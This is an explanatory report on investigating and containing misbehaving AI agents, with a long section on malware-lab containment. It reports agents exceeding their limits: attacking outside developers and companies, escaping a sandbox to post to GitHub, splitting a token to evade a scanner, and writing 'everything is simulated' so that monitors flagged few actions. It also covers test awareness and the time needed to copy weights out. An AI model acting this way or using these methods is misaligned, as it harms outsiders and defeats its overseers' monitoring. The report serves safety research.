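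Conversation with Mythos 5 still produced useful evidence about how it went wrong. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave reasons that didn't support its conclusion. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. All of its invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm it.

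### Letting it act in a simulated world

In those reruns, each time Mythos 5 tried to use a tool, simulation software with no internet access wrote a plausible result based on the original incident, so no command reached a real computer. This is safer than putting an agent on a sealed machine, because the agent could still attack that machine.

The same approach can show whether a fault is widespread. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target. Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 8 and 7 percent, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 1 percent or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

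The models' reasons for holding back are as informative as how often they held back. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly described the attack in its written reasoning as harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but it also held back mainly because of practical obstacles and might well have attacked if that had been easier.

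A simulation can't show whether an attack would have worked, because the replies are invented. These experiments also covered only hacking challenges, and a captured model might behave differently when negotiating with a person or looking for computers to run on.

### When the model recognises the test

A simulated world is useful only if the model treats it as real, or behaves the same either way. Recent models often suspect that it isn't real. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, gives the institute's newest figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own published measurements in detail. The figures below count different things, so they don't form a ranking.

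| Model | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | Runs of one pre-release test in which it considered whether it was under evaluation | 96% | 凤凰网 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice it made | 43% | cheema |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated hacking runs in which it described its tool results as fabricated | 89% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
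| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 24% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated hacking runs in which it suspected a test of its alignment | 2% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Mythos 5 | Correct identification of that purpose when asked afterwards | 45% | Järviniemi and colleagues |

The 43 percent figure is the most useful of these for an investigator because it concerns what the model did, even if the model never mentions its suspicions. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model was internally treating the situation as a test. A judge then scored how strongly those signs were connected to a concrete choice, from 1 to 10, and 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more. For three earlier Anthropic models, the share was between 32 and 36 percent. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour,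 or in which direction.

Suspicion can distort a result in either direction. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave well because of it, leading investigators to underestimate the danger. They will overestimate it if the model believes nothing around it is real and does things it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues met both problems. Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much better at recognising alignment tests, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had improved. The researchers also left GPT-6 Astra out of the Mythos 5 reruns because it was too aware of the simulation.

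They nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings simulated. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking a real person. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation deserves much less weight, so a rerun can show that a captured model is dangerous much more convincingly than it can show that one is safe.

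Models may also hide abilities without anyone training them to. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats GPT-6 Astra as a real example of the problem that the sandbagging game created artificially.

### Reading its reasoning

Investigators can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, known as its chain of thought. METR relied largely on this reasoning to explain why IM1's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Järviniemi and colleagues also consider it crucial to their work. But chains of thought are becoming less dependable. In AISI's technical report of December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

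Models can now do more without writing anything down. AISI gave them mathematics problems and allowed no written working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Newer models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI always told the models to leave the subject out, so its tests don't show how often they do so unprompted.

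A model can write differently when it knows it has an audience. Google's Gemini 4 Argon noted in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told that a monitor was watching. Investigators might therefore learn more from a captured model if its prompt doesn't mention the investigation.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the problem will grow. Models with better pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, reasoned better without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, could increase its control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

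Written reasoning still has some use for investigators. AISI thinks monitoring still works well when the behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, and escaping from a well-built sandbox may require a lot of reasoning. The inquiry into IM1 may have come at a good time, since investigators could have less reasoning to read in a similar inquiry into a model from 2027.

### Giving it a live connection

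Making a test real removes some of the doubt about whether the model believes it is real. This is close to what AISI was doing when Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer. According to Transformer, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access to find out what they could do in the real world. The models were supposed to stay within the task, but nothing physically prevented them from going beyond it, so the attack involved no sandbox failure.

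iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives the results. AISI made 122 attempts with seven models over four days and found 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In one run, an agent leaked its own account credentials in a public place so that other agents taking the same test could use them. AISI noticed the activity when its security monitoring flagged a connection through Tor, an anonymising network, and it shut down the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The developer rejected the malicious code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

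Those runs showed, more convincingly than a simulation would have, that the model could create fake people and use them against a real maintainer. But most runs were uneventful, and if each had the same 8 percent chance of trouble, ten in a row would pass without trouble about 43 percent of the time. Investigators who gave a captured model a live connection would need many runs before good behaviour was much reassurance, and each run would put outsiders at risk. AISI learned more about the causes from its simulated reruns, which put nobody at risk.

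### How OpenAI brought back its long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case in which the company paused a misbehaving model, reran it and returned it to use. The model, which OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points. Staff were using it internally, with limited access and monitoring, when it began to get around restrictions.

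In one evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, which OpenAI uses for internal messaging, but the benchmark's public instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found a way past the block on outside access and submitted its work to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the leak, because other participants had already seen the work. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm.

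In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it replayed "a small set" of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

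The replay was a reasonable test of whether the new safeguards would catch known kinds of misbehaviour. It also showed that the model was still misbehaving, since there were misaligned actions to catch. OpenAI was therefore relying heavily on the monitor when it brought the model back.

OpenAI chose situations whose failures it already understood and used such failures to design its new tests, so success there is weak evidence about how the model would handle tricks it had not yet tried. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original action, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the model doesn't repeat the action, it could have improved or happened to take another route, or the reconstruction could be missing some detail. OpenAI didn't report the number of situations or runs, the catch rate, or whether the model recognised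 the replays as tests.

The incidents that the monitor missed and OpenAI considered minor would worry someone holding a captured model. In one, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and started connecting to other running machines. It got into some that belonged to the same user and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines, without a good reason for either. This may be a nuisance inside a company that trusts its staff and watches its network, but in a laboratory holding a rogue AI it could be the beginning of an escape.

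OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, and reported no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks since the model's return. That finding covered only the redeployed model's use under those safeguards. It did not cover the company's hacking evaluations, in which agents had spent much of the two weeks before publication attacking Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network.

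## How do malware analysts run live samples, and how often has one escaped?

Malware analysts have been running malicious programs for decades. They face the same choice as anyone studying a captured model, since a sealed run may show very little and a connected one can hurt people outside. Few escapes have been documented, but hardly anyone has been counting them.

### From snapshot to reset

An analyst usually starts with a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running as a program on a real one (the host). Software called a hypervisor keeps the two apart. The analyst installs an ordinary operating system, adds some documents and browsing history so that the machine looks like someone uses it, and saves a snapshot, a complete copy of the machine's state. The analyst then copies in the malware sample and runs it. Monitoring tools record which files it changes, which programs it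 launches and which addresses it tries to reach. Afterwards, the analyst restores the snapshot, which undoes everything the sample did to the virtual machine.

Most malware tries to connect to the internet soon after it starts, so analysts often set up a second virtual machine to imitate the internet. This machine answers every domain name lookup with its own IP address, then provides fake web pages, mail servers and downloads. The analyst can see what the sample requested without any traffic leaving the host.

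Malware can sometimes detect a simulated internet. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, tried to contact a nonsense web address and shut down if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the address, so the worm got no answer on the real internet. It would have shut down in a sandbox that answers every request, which may be why its author included the check. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher studying the worm, stopped most of the outbreak by registering the address.

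The records should come from somewhere the sample can't reach. Malware that takes over an operating system can alter what the monitoring tools inside it report, much as IM1's agents faked some of their tool calls. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), a review by Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues of research that involved running malware, recommends monitoring from a more privileged position than the malware has, such as the hypervisor. Researchers did this in about three-quarters of the papers reviewed.

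Some samples look for signs of a virtual machine and stop if they find any. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues had operated a malware laboratory for six years when they described it in *GQ* (2011). It kept a group of small physical computers for these samples. To reset one, the laboratory cut its power remotely and wrote a clean copy of Windows to its disk, which took about six minutes. A sample on a physical machine has no hypervisor to break out of, so safety depends on the network controls and on how thorough the wipe is.

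Runs also need to last long enough. In early 2006 GQ caught 66 worms from 14 families and measured how long each took to infect the next machine. Some needed only a few seconds, but several took more than three minutes and one took over seven and a half. An analyst who stopped after two minutes would have concluded that some of these worms didn't spread.

### Why analysts connect samples to the internet

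Much malware does little until it receives instructions. One example is the bot, a program that puts a computer under someone else's control as part of a network called a botnet. A spam bot must connect to its controller to get a message and a list of addresses to send it to, but once connected, it can send real spam, attack websites or help hide other criminals' traffic.

Internet access doesn't guarantee a useful run. Rossow and colleagues ran 10,670 samples with limited internet access, and only 4,235 (39.7 percent) showed any network activity. They normally ran each sample for at least an hour, but stopped after 15 minutes if it had shown none. Some of those 4,235 samples received only error messages, and others contacted servers that security organisations had taken over from criminals.

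The analyst doesn't control these outside servers, so the same sample may behave differently a week later because its controller has changed its orders or disappeared. In *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti called this dependence on outside servers an unsolved problem for both repeating and containing an analysis.

Some researchers have avoided the danger by running real bots against imitation controllers, with no outside connection. Kreibich and colleagues accept that this is safe, but point out that it takes a lot of work and that analysts often want to see the real controller's orders. An imitation can only give orders that the researchers already know.

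Botlab, a system for studying spam botnets, let samples reach the internet but blocked traffic to risky ports (the numbered channels that network services use). It also limited how fast a sample could send data and how long it could run. The researchers eventually stopped analysing new samples because even a harmless-looking message to a controller might cause infected computers elsewhere to send harmful traffic, without any malware leaving the laboratory.

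### Deciding one connection at a time

GQ controls each connection separately. A gateway sits between the infected machines and the internet. When a sample opens a connection, the gateway refers it to a separate computer, the containment server, which determines how to handle it. The server can forward the connection, slow it down, drop it or send it to a different destination. It can also rewrite the contents on the way through, or "reflect" the connection to a sink, a server inside the laboratory that accepts whatever it receives. In one example, an infected machine requests a program from a website. The containment server asks the website for a different file, then changes the reply so that the sample receives only a notice that its file doesn't exist. Another filter caps the rate of connections, however the containment server handles them.

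For a new sample, the researchers first sent all its traffic to the sink and read it to work out which connections fetched orders and which were attacks. Then they let through only the connections for orders, using the narrowest rules they could. For example, they might permit web requests that followed one particular pattern but not all web traffic, because malware can also attack over the web. They reran the sample and adjusted the rules until the sample worked and its attacks stayed inside.

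In one GQ activity report, a machine infected with the spam bot Grum kept producing spam for the researchers to study, even though fewer than one in 200 of its connections reached the internet. The gateway forwarded 682 connections to the bot's controller and redirected 144,997 mail connections to an imitation mail server.

Starting from a complete block also protected the team from its own mistakes. In 2008 it was running relay machines for the Storm botnet and thought it understood them well. Articles often said that these relays did nothing malicious themselves. That June, unexpected file-transfer connections began arriving at the sink. Someone higher up in the botnet was trying to use the relays to log in to other people's websites and plant malicious code. If the team had relied on the published descriptions and blocked only known attacks, its machines would have helped break into those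 sites.

The rules worked less well in 2009 with another spam bot, Waledac. The bots tried to reach Google's mail service and went quiet when the imitation server didn't return Google's usual greeting, so the researchers let a single test message through to a real Gmail server. Soon afterwards, their machines appeared on a public blocklist of suspected spam sources. Waledac had introduced itself to the server with an unusual word, and Google had recognised it and reported the address. The message wasn't spam, and there's no sign that it hurt anyone, but the researchers had judged it harmless without noticing the word that Google spotted immediately. They stopped permitting such messages.

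They then changed the imitation mail server so that it contacted the real one, copied its greeting and repeated it to the bot. This made the imitation more convincing, but it also required new connections to outside servers. Making a sandbox more realistic often requires more egress, meaning data or connections that leave it.

Rules written for one family of malware may not suit the next sample with the same label. In February 2010 the team found a sample that sometimes behaved like the MegaD bot and sometimes like the Grum bot. This is another reason to start by blocking everything, even when the sample looks familiar.

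GQ had no tool for checking that a set of rules did what its author intended, which Kreibich and colleagues call a deficiency. They relied instead on hourly and daily reports and on checking whether blocklists included their own addresses. They wrote that, in their experience, tight containment could guarantee that a sample did no harm to others, as long as analysts could tell its attacks from its requests for instructions. Their six years of results are good evidence for the method, but "guarantee" is too strong, because GQ's safety also depended on the untested assumption that malware could not break out of a virtual machine.

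### What published experiments reported

GQ was unusually careful. Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 whose experiments involved running malware, about 40 percent of them from the leading security conferences. They judged that 28 of the papers needed containment. Six of those described their containment, 20 left it unclear, and two reported deliberately using none. Papers from the leading conferences did hardly any better, with three of 11 describing containment clearly.

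An experiment may have been safe even if the paper was unclear about containment. The researchers may have lacked space or thought the subject too routine to mention. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt and checked related technical reports for the missing details, but seldom found them. In three-quarters of the 36 papers, researchers gave their samples internet access, so containment was often the only thing protecting outsiders.

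The review also found weaknesses in the science. Only one paper met all the most important criteria that applied to it, and more than half failed three or more. In at least nine papers, the problems were serious enough to cast doubt on the paper's basic correctness. Some had probably counted harmless programs as malware, which is an easy mistake with samples from public analysis services. Rossow and colleagues estimated that between 3 and 33 percent of the files in one such collection were legitimate software.

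In their own runs, more than a third of the malware families that used the network had at least one sample that sent out a detail of the machine it was on, such as its internet address, user name or exact version of Windows. Millions of computers share some of these details, but an unusual user name or a fixed address could help a criminal recognise the same sandbox next time. The malware might then behave differently there, or the criminal might attack the sandbox.

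The review covers academic research published by 2011, so it is weak evidence about today's commercial sandboxes, but its safety advice has lasted. *Prudent Practices* says researchers should at least redirect spam and attempted infections and stop floods of traffic aimed at other people's servers. They should also describe their containment and, ideally, watch for breaches and discuss them. VUSec, a security group in Amsterdam, incorporates this work in its guide *Threats to Validity and Relevance in Security Research* and acknowledges making several of the mistakes listed there.

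Official advice is more basic. In a 2013 guide to malware incidents, the US standards agency NIST recommends running a sample on an isolated test system rather than on a computer in everyday use. This is sound, but it leaves the hardest part, deciding how isolated the system should be, to the analyst.

### Passing samples around

Analysts often need to send each other live malware. By custom, they put it in an archive encrypted with the password "infected". This stops mail filters from deleting the file and makes it hard to run the sample by accident, but it doesn't keep the file secret, because everyone in the field knows the password. Analysts also change the file's name so that a double click won't start it, and rewrite dangerous web addresses so that nobody can click on them. Often they can send a hash instead of the file, which is enough to confirm that they mean the same sample.

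Antivirus companies have traditionally exchanged samples with people they know and trust. Researchers can also download live malware from public collections, sometimes after little more than registering. These customs work well against accidents but do little to stop someone who wants the malware. This is tolerable because a determined criminal can usually get it elsewhere.

Analysts were already arguing about how to handle captured malware in 1988. On the evening of November 2, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, began spreading through the early internet and overloading the computers it reached. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had copies that night. By the morning of November 4, both groups had decompiled the worm, turning the finished program back into source code that a programmer could read and change.

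On November 8 the National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to discuss the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case* reported that the meeting was closed to the press, despite some researchers' objections. Attendees decided not to publish their decompiled code, according to *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988). They feared that the worm used too many little-known techniques and would give other attackers a framework for a new worm.

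The center also asked Purdue University, where Spafford worked, to remove its files on the worm from where others could access them. Purdue agreed to be cooperative, although it didn't think the files were dangerous. In the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*, Spafford said that someone with a large part of the source code might build something worse. But he also said that the people running the affected computers wanted to see the code to be sure it had done no hidden damage and that they had closed every hole.

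Spafford thought that withholding the worm's code could only delay its spread. By December 8, he knew of at least eleven decompiled versions and was sure that at least ten times as many were finished or in progress. One version he studied could be turned back into a program almost identical to the original, so the danger was real. His own report explained in detail how the worm worked but left out nearly all of its source code. In *The Internet Worm*, Spafford (1989) went further and argued that restricting detailed information would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to help in the next crisis.

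Spafford was probably right in 1988, because the worm had reached thousands of computers and anyone with a copy and enough skill could decompile it. Even so, a delay of a few weeks had some value while vendors and users were still installing the repairs. The argument for openness is much weaker when only one organisation holds the program, because withholding it could keep it out of circulation permanently.

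### Escapes on record

The earliest well-documented case involved a program meant to be useful. Around 1980, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto wrote worms that copied themselves to idle computers to share out large calculations. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes leaving a small one running overnight. By morning, dozens of computers had crashed, some of them behind locked doors. When someone restarted a computer, the worm soon loaded a copy of itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy had become corrupted, so that the worm kept searching for healthy machines but never gained any.

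The researchers had prepared a message to stop every copy of the worm. They sent it and all the copies stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. They had also left the software needed to write to a disk out of the worm, so it couldn't damage anyone's files. Afterwards, they built a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shut down any worm that grew beyond a set size.

The worm ran with permission on colleagues' computers, not in a sandbox, and its limit on the number of copies failed. The emergency stop worked because the experimenters had written the worm and built the stop in beforehand. An analyst can't count on finding one in somebody else's malware.

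During the Morris outbreak, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory risked reinfection to test an early repair. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) reports that staff installed the repair on one computer and reconnected it to the network to see whether the worm would get back in, which it did. An Army laboratory handled a similar exposure better by building a specially protected computer and connecting it as bait to catch a live copy.

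The clearest case of an accident by an investigator happened in July 2001, when a researcher in the FBI's cyber-protection unit set off SirCam, a worm that attaches itself to documents from an infected computer and emails them to other people. Bridis reports in *FBI Cyber Researcher Unleashes Virus That E-Mails Private Agency Documents* that at least eight documents went to outsiders. One, an analysis of a different worm, was marked for official use only. The FBI said that no sensitive or classified information about continuing investigations had leaked, and the worm didn't spread to other computers in the unit.

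SirCam collects addresses from the user's address book and from web pages saved by the browser. One recipient, a Belgian security expert who ran a website about break-ins, guessed that the researcher had visited the site on the infected computer. If so, the worm ran outside any sandbox, on a machine that the researcher also used for browsing and work documents and that could send email directly to the outside world. The researcher did not comment, so it isn't certain that the infection happened during an analysis.

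Accidents like the FBI's also happened elsewhere. Bridis wrote that it wasn't uncommon for virus researchers to infect their own computers by mistake. In HITB's *NIPC feels SirCam Worm's Bite* (2001), the virus expert Rob Rosenberger said that other experts had made similar mistakes while analysing viruses. Neither account gives a number or names another case, but both suggest that many small accidents are missing from the public record.

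Analysts' files can also leak without anyone running them. In February 2011, hackers from Anonymous published partly decompiled code from Stuxnet, the worm that had damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, after finding it in emails stolen from HBGary, a US security company. Stuxnet was already in wide circulation, so the leak probably made little difference. But a company with a perfectly sealed sandbox could have lost the code in the same way.

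Analysis systems also send out some traffic by design, and GQ's message to Gmail is a small, documented example. The two experiments without containment in Rossow's review may have done more harm, since their samples were free to attack other people, but the review doesn't establish that any did. The creators of CWSandbox, a widely used analysis system, acknowledged that it might cause some harm to other machines on its network, but their warning doesn't document an actual attack.

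### Flaws that made an escape possible

None of these cases involved malware breaking through a hypervisor. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a sample doing that during analysis and then spreading, although flaws that would allow it exist.

In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns the virtual-machine company VMware, repaired three flaws and warned that attackers appeared to be using them already. Together, the flaws could let someone with administrator control inside a virtual machine take over the host. Malware in a sandbox often has that control from the start, because analysts want to see everything it can do. The March flaws count as real escapes from virtual machines, but Broadcom did not link them to malware laboratories in its warning. Two months later, contestants at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin showed that further escapes were possible by breaking out of two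 VMware products using other flaws.

In 2015 a researcher at CrowdStrike announced VENOM, a flaw in the simulated floppy-disk drive of QEMU, a free program for running virtual machines. The flaw had been there since 2004 and could let code break out of a virtual machine. GQ used QEMU for some of its infected machines, so the assumption that nothing could get out may have been wrong for the whole six years. There's no sign that any sample exploited the flaw.

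The tools that examine a sample can be vulnerable too. In 2017 two Google researchers found that a specially made file could take over a Windows computer when Microsoft's antivirus engine scanned the file, even if the user never opened it. The flaw was in the small simulated environment where the engine ran parts of suspicious files. Microsoft released a fix within days and knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

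In 2022 the security company CySource submitted a specially made file, as a test, to VirusTotal, a service that passes files to dozens of antivirus engines. The file ran commands on several of the machines that processed it. VirusTotal replied that these machines belonged to other companies that received its samples. CySource released no malware, but the test showed that a submitted file can reach other organisations, and that each of them needs its own containment.

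Some attackers target malware analysts. In January 2021, Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as security researchers, befriended real ones online and sent them programming projects containing hidden malware. Later that year, the security company ESET found an altered copy of IDA Pro, a popular program for taking malware apart, that would infect the computer of any analyst who installed it. Both attacks target the analyst's ordinary computer, where an intruder may be able to copy stored samples or change the sandbox's settings without having to escape from the sandbox.

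### How much a clean record is worth

No organisation collects reports of malware escaping from analysts, and a laboratory that has an accident has good reasons to keep quiet. Even a laboratory willing to report an escape may not know it happened, because most samples are copies of malware already loose on thousands of computers. One more infection looks like all the others, and nobody would think to trace it to a sandbox.

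The known cases were easy to notice, and a program that spread quietly from a laboratory would probably not be among them. Xerox's computers stopped working, and SirCam sent strangers email from an FBI account. GQ's researchers learned about their Waledac problem because they were checking blocklists.

People can also stop looking too early. One participant in the response to the Morris worm judged it "pretty much eliminated" by 6 p.m. on November 4, 1988, but the Army's bait computer caught another copy six and a half hours later.

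A laboratory with good records can calculate an upper limit on its chance of an escape, even if it has never had one. If the chance in each run is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest chance reasonably compatible with a clean record. For large n the answer is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit is about 0.3 percent, or three escapes per thousand runs. If the true chance were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

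The 0.3 percent figure is an upper limit, and the real chance of escape could be far lower. But if a laboratory can't rule out a 0.3 percent chance per run, it also can't rule out a 26 percent chance of at least one escape in 100 further runs. That might be tolerable for common malware, but it would be alarming if a single escape could do lasting harm.

The rule assumes that the laboratory would notice any escape. If it would notice only one escape in ten, its 1,000 runs provide no more evidence than 100 fully observed ones, and the bound rises to 3 percent. If nobody checks for escapes, a record of none provides no bound.

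The bound also assumes that future runs will be like the past ones, and that the past runs tested the containment. If 39.7 percent of samples use the network, as in the runs by Rossow and colleagues, only about 400 of the 1,000 runs tested the network controls, and the bound for those runs is closer to 0.8 percent. By one antivirus company's labels, almost 80 percent of the samples in Rossow's collection came from 10 percent of the malware families, so a thousand clean runs could be mostly repeated tests of the same few families.

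The larger problem is that ordinary malware rarely tries to break out of a hypervisor. Its authors can make money from badly protected computers, and a working hypervisor escape is too valuable to waste on a sample that analysts will soon study. The record is therefore good evidence that a careful laboratory can hold common malware, but little evidence that it could hold a program that arrives with a new escape, or an AI agent that could look for one during the run.

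## Is a capable AI agent harder to contain than malware?

A capable agent is harder than ordinary malware to keep from harming outsiders, because it can look for a way out while it runs. But a large agent is much harder to copy, because its weights take up a lot of space and need expensive hardware. In 2026, agents from four developers reached real systems during tests, usually through a connection someone had left open by mistake.

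### Fixed tricks and open-ended search

Malware carries the methods its author gave it. If none of them works in a particular sandbox, the malware fails, and it will probably fail the same way if it is run again. Whoever controls it can send new instructions, but has to think of them first. An AI agent uses the result of each attempt to work out another, so it can find a flaw nobody knew about, as agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

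An alignment assessment that Anthropic published in September shows how long such a search can last. Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. Within its first 70 actions, it decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It needed an account to do that, and an email address to open the account. It spent hundreds of actions trying email providers and looking for a phone number to register with, and tried to get money to pay for a number. It published the package at about action 1,400. Ordinary malware would have stopped at the registration page unless its author had prepared for it.

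The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. By comparison, the slowest worm that GQ measured in 2006 took about seven and a half minutes to infect another machine. A sandbox that contains an agent for the first hour may still fail later in the run.

Agents also have weaknesses that malware doesn't, such as being able to respond when people tell them to stop. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and added a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three turns since reading it. An internal research model gave up in every rerun once its target had disappeared and its instructions allowed it to quit without penalty. Investigators should use controls like these but can't depend on them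 with a captured model that may already have ignored instructions.

Agents usually write down their plans too, so a monitor can read them, but what they write can mislead the monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated. Without the written reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50 percent.

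### How long a model takes to copy

A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds to copy, or about 93 days. At 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times faster, it takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over 2 hours.

| What leaves | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A worm of 1 megabyte | 8 seconds | Less than a hundredth of a second |
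| A model with 27 billion weights, at four bits each (13.5 gigabytes) | 30 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| The same model at two bytes per weight (54 gigabytes) | 5 days | About 7 minutes |
| A model of 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

These times assume that the connection carries nothing else and never drops. An agent could shorten them by rounding the weights from 16 bits each to 4, which would cut the 93 days to 23 with some loss of ability in the model. Using ten connections of the same speed would cut the time by another factor of ten.

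A 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 15 gigabytes in 34 hours, the length of Anthropic's longest run. That is 1.5 percent of the terabyte model, but all of the smallest model in the table. A speed limit therefore gives investigators weeks to notice that a large model is being copied out, but perhaps only a day for a small one. A large model would also need a suitable server at the other end, while a worm can run on almost any computer.

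An agent's commands normally run on a different machine from the one that holds its weights, so the agent would have to break into the second machine before it could send the weights anywhere. Investigators would remove this obstacle if they put the model and its tools on a single computer for convenience.

### Harm through a thin connection

Slowing the connection does far less to prevent attacks on outsiders than to prevent the model from being copied. At 1 kilobit per second, copying the terabyte model would take more than 250 years, but an agent could send a 1,000-character command (about 8,000 bits) in eight seconds. In 34 hours, it could send about 15,000 such commands.

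The agents that attacked Hugging Face did all their damage by sending orders from inside OpenAI while their weights stayed there. Mythos 5's package did its harm through other people's computers. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get into the company's live database.

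Name lookups, the requests that turn a web address into a numerical one, can give a model enough of a connection to do harm. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a harmful behavior into a model's weights that worked through lookups alone. A lookup service limited to approved names stopped it.

An agent can also affect other agents by leaving them instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in the package cache. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), imagines the same thing happening among personal agents that share email, Slack messages and documents, and thinks such a network has what a worm needs. The agents reading the worm would already have their own models and computers, so it could consist only of text, and the size of the weights would not help contain it.

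### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testing company Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet.

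The PyPI attack was one of the three incidents. In another, Opus 4.7 couldn't find the hidden text and came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four runs, and in one it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

The third incident involved the internal research model. Its target was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down before the model finished. The model searched for it, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into outsiders' systems. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

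Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It then got into an outsider's machine, took administrator control and read someone's personal information.

In two of the four incidents, the trouble began when an exercise had become impossible to complete. It takes little effort to check that a task can be completed and that the command for giving up works, a precaution malware analysts never needed.

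### What Anthropic learned by rerunning the models

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September after rerunning the models from the first three incidents. Like AISI, it edited transcripts and let the models continue from them with simulated results.

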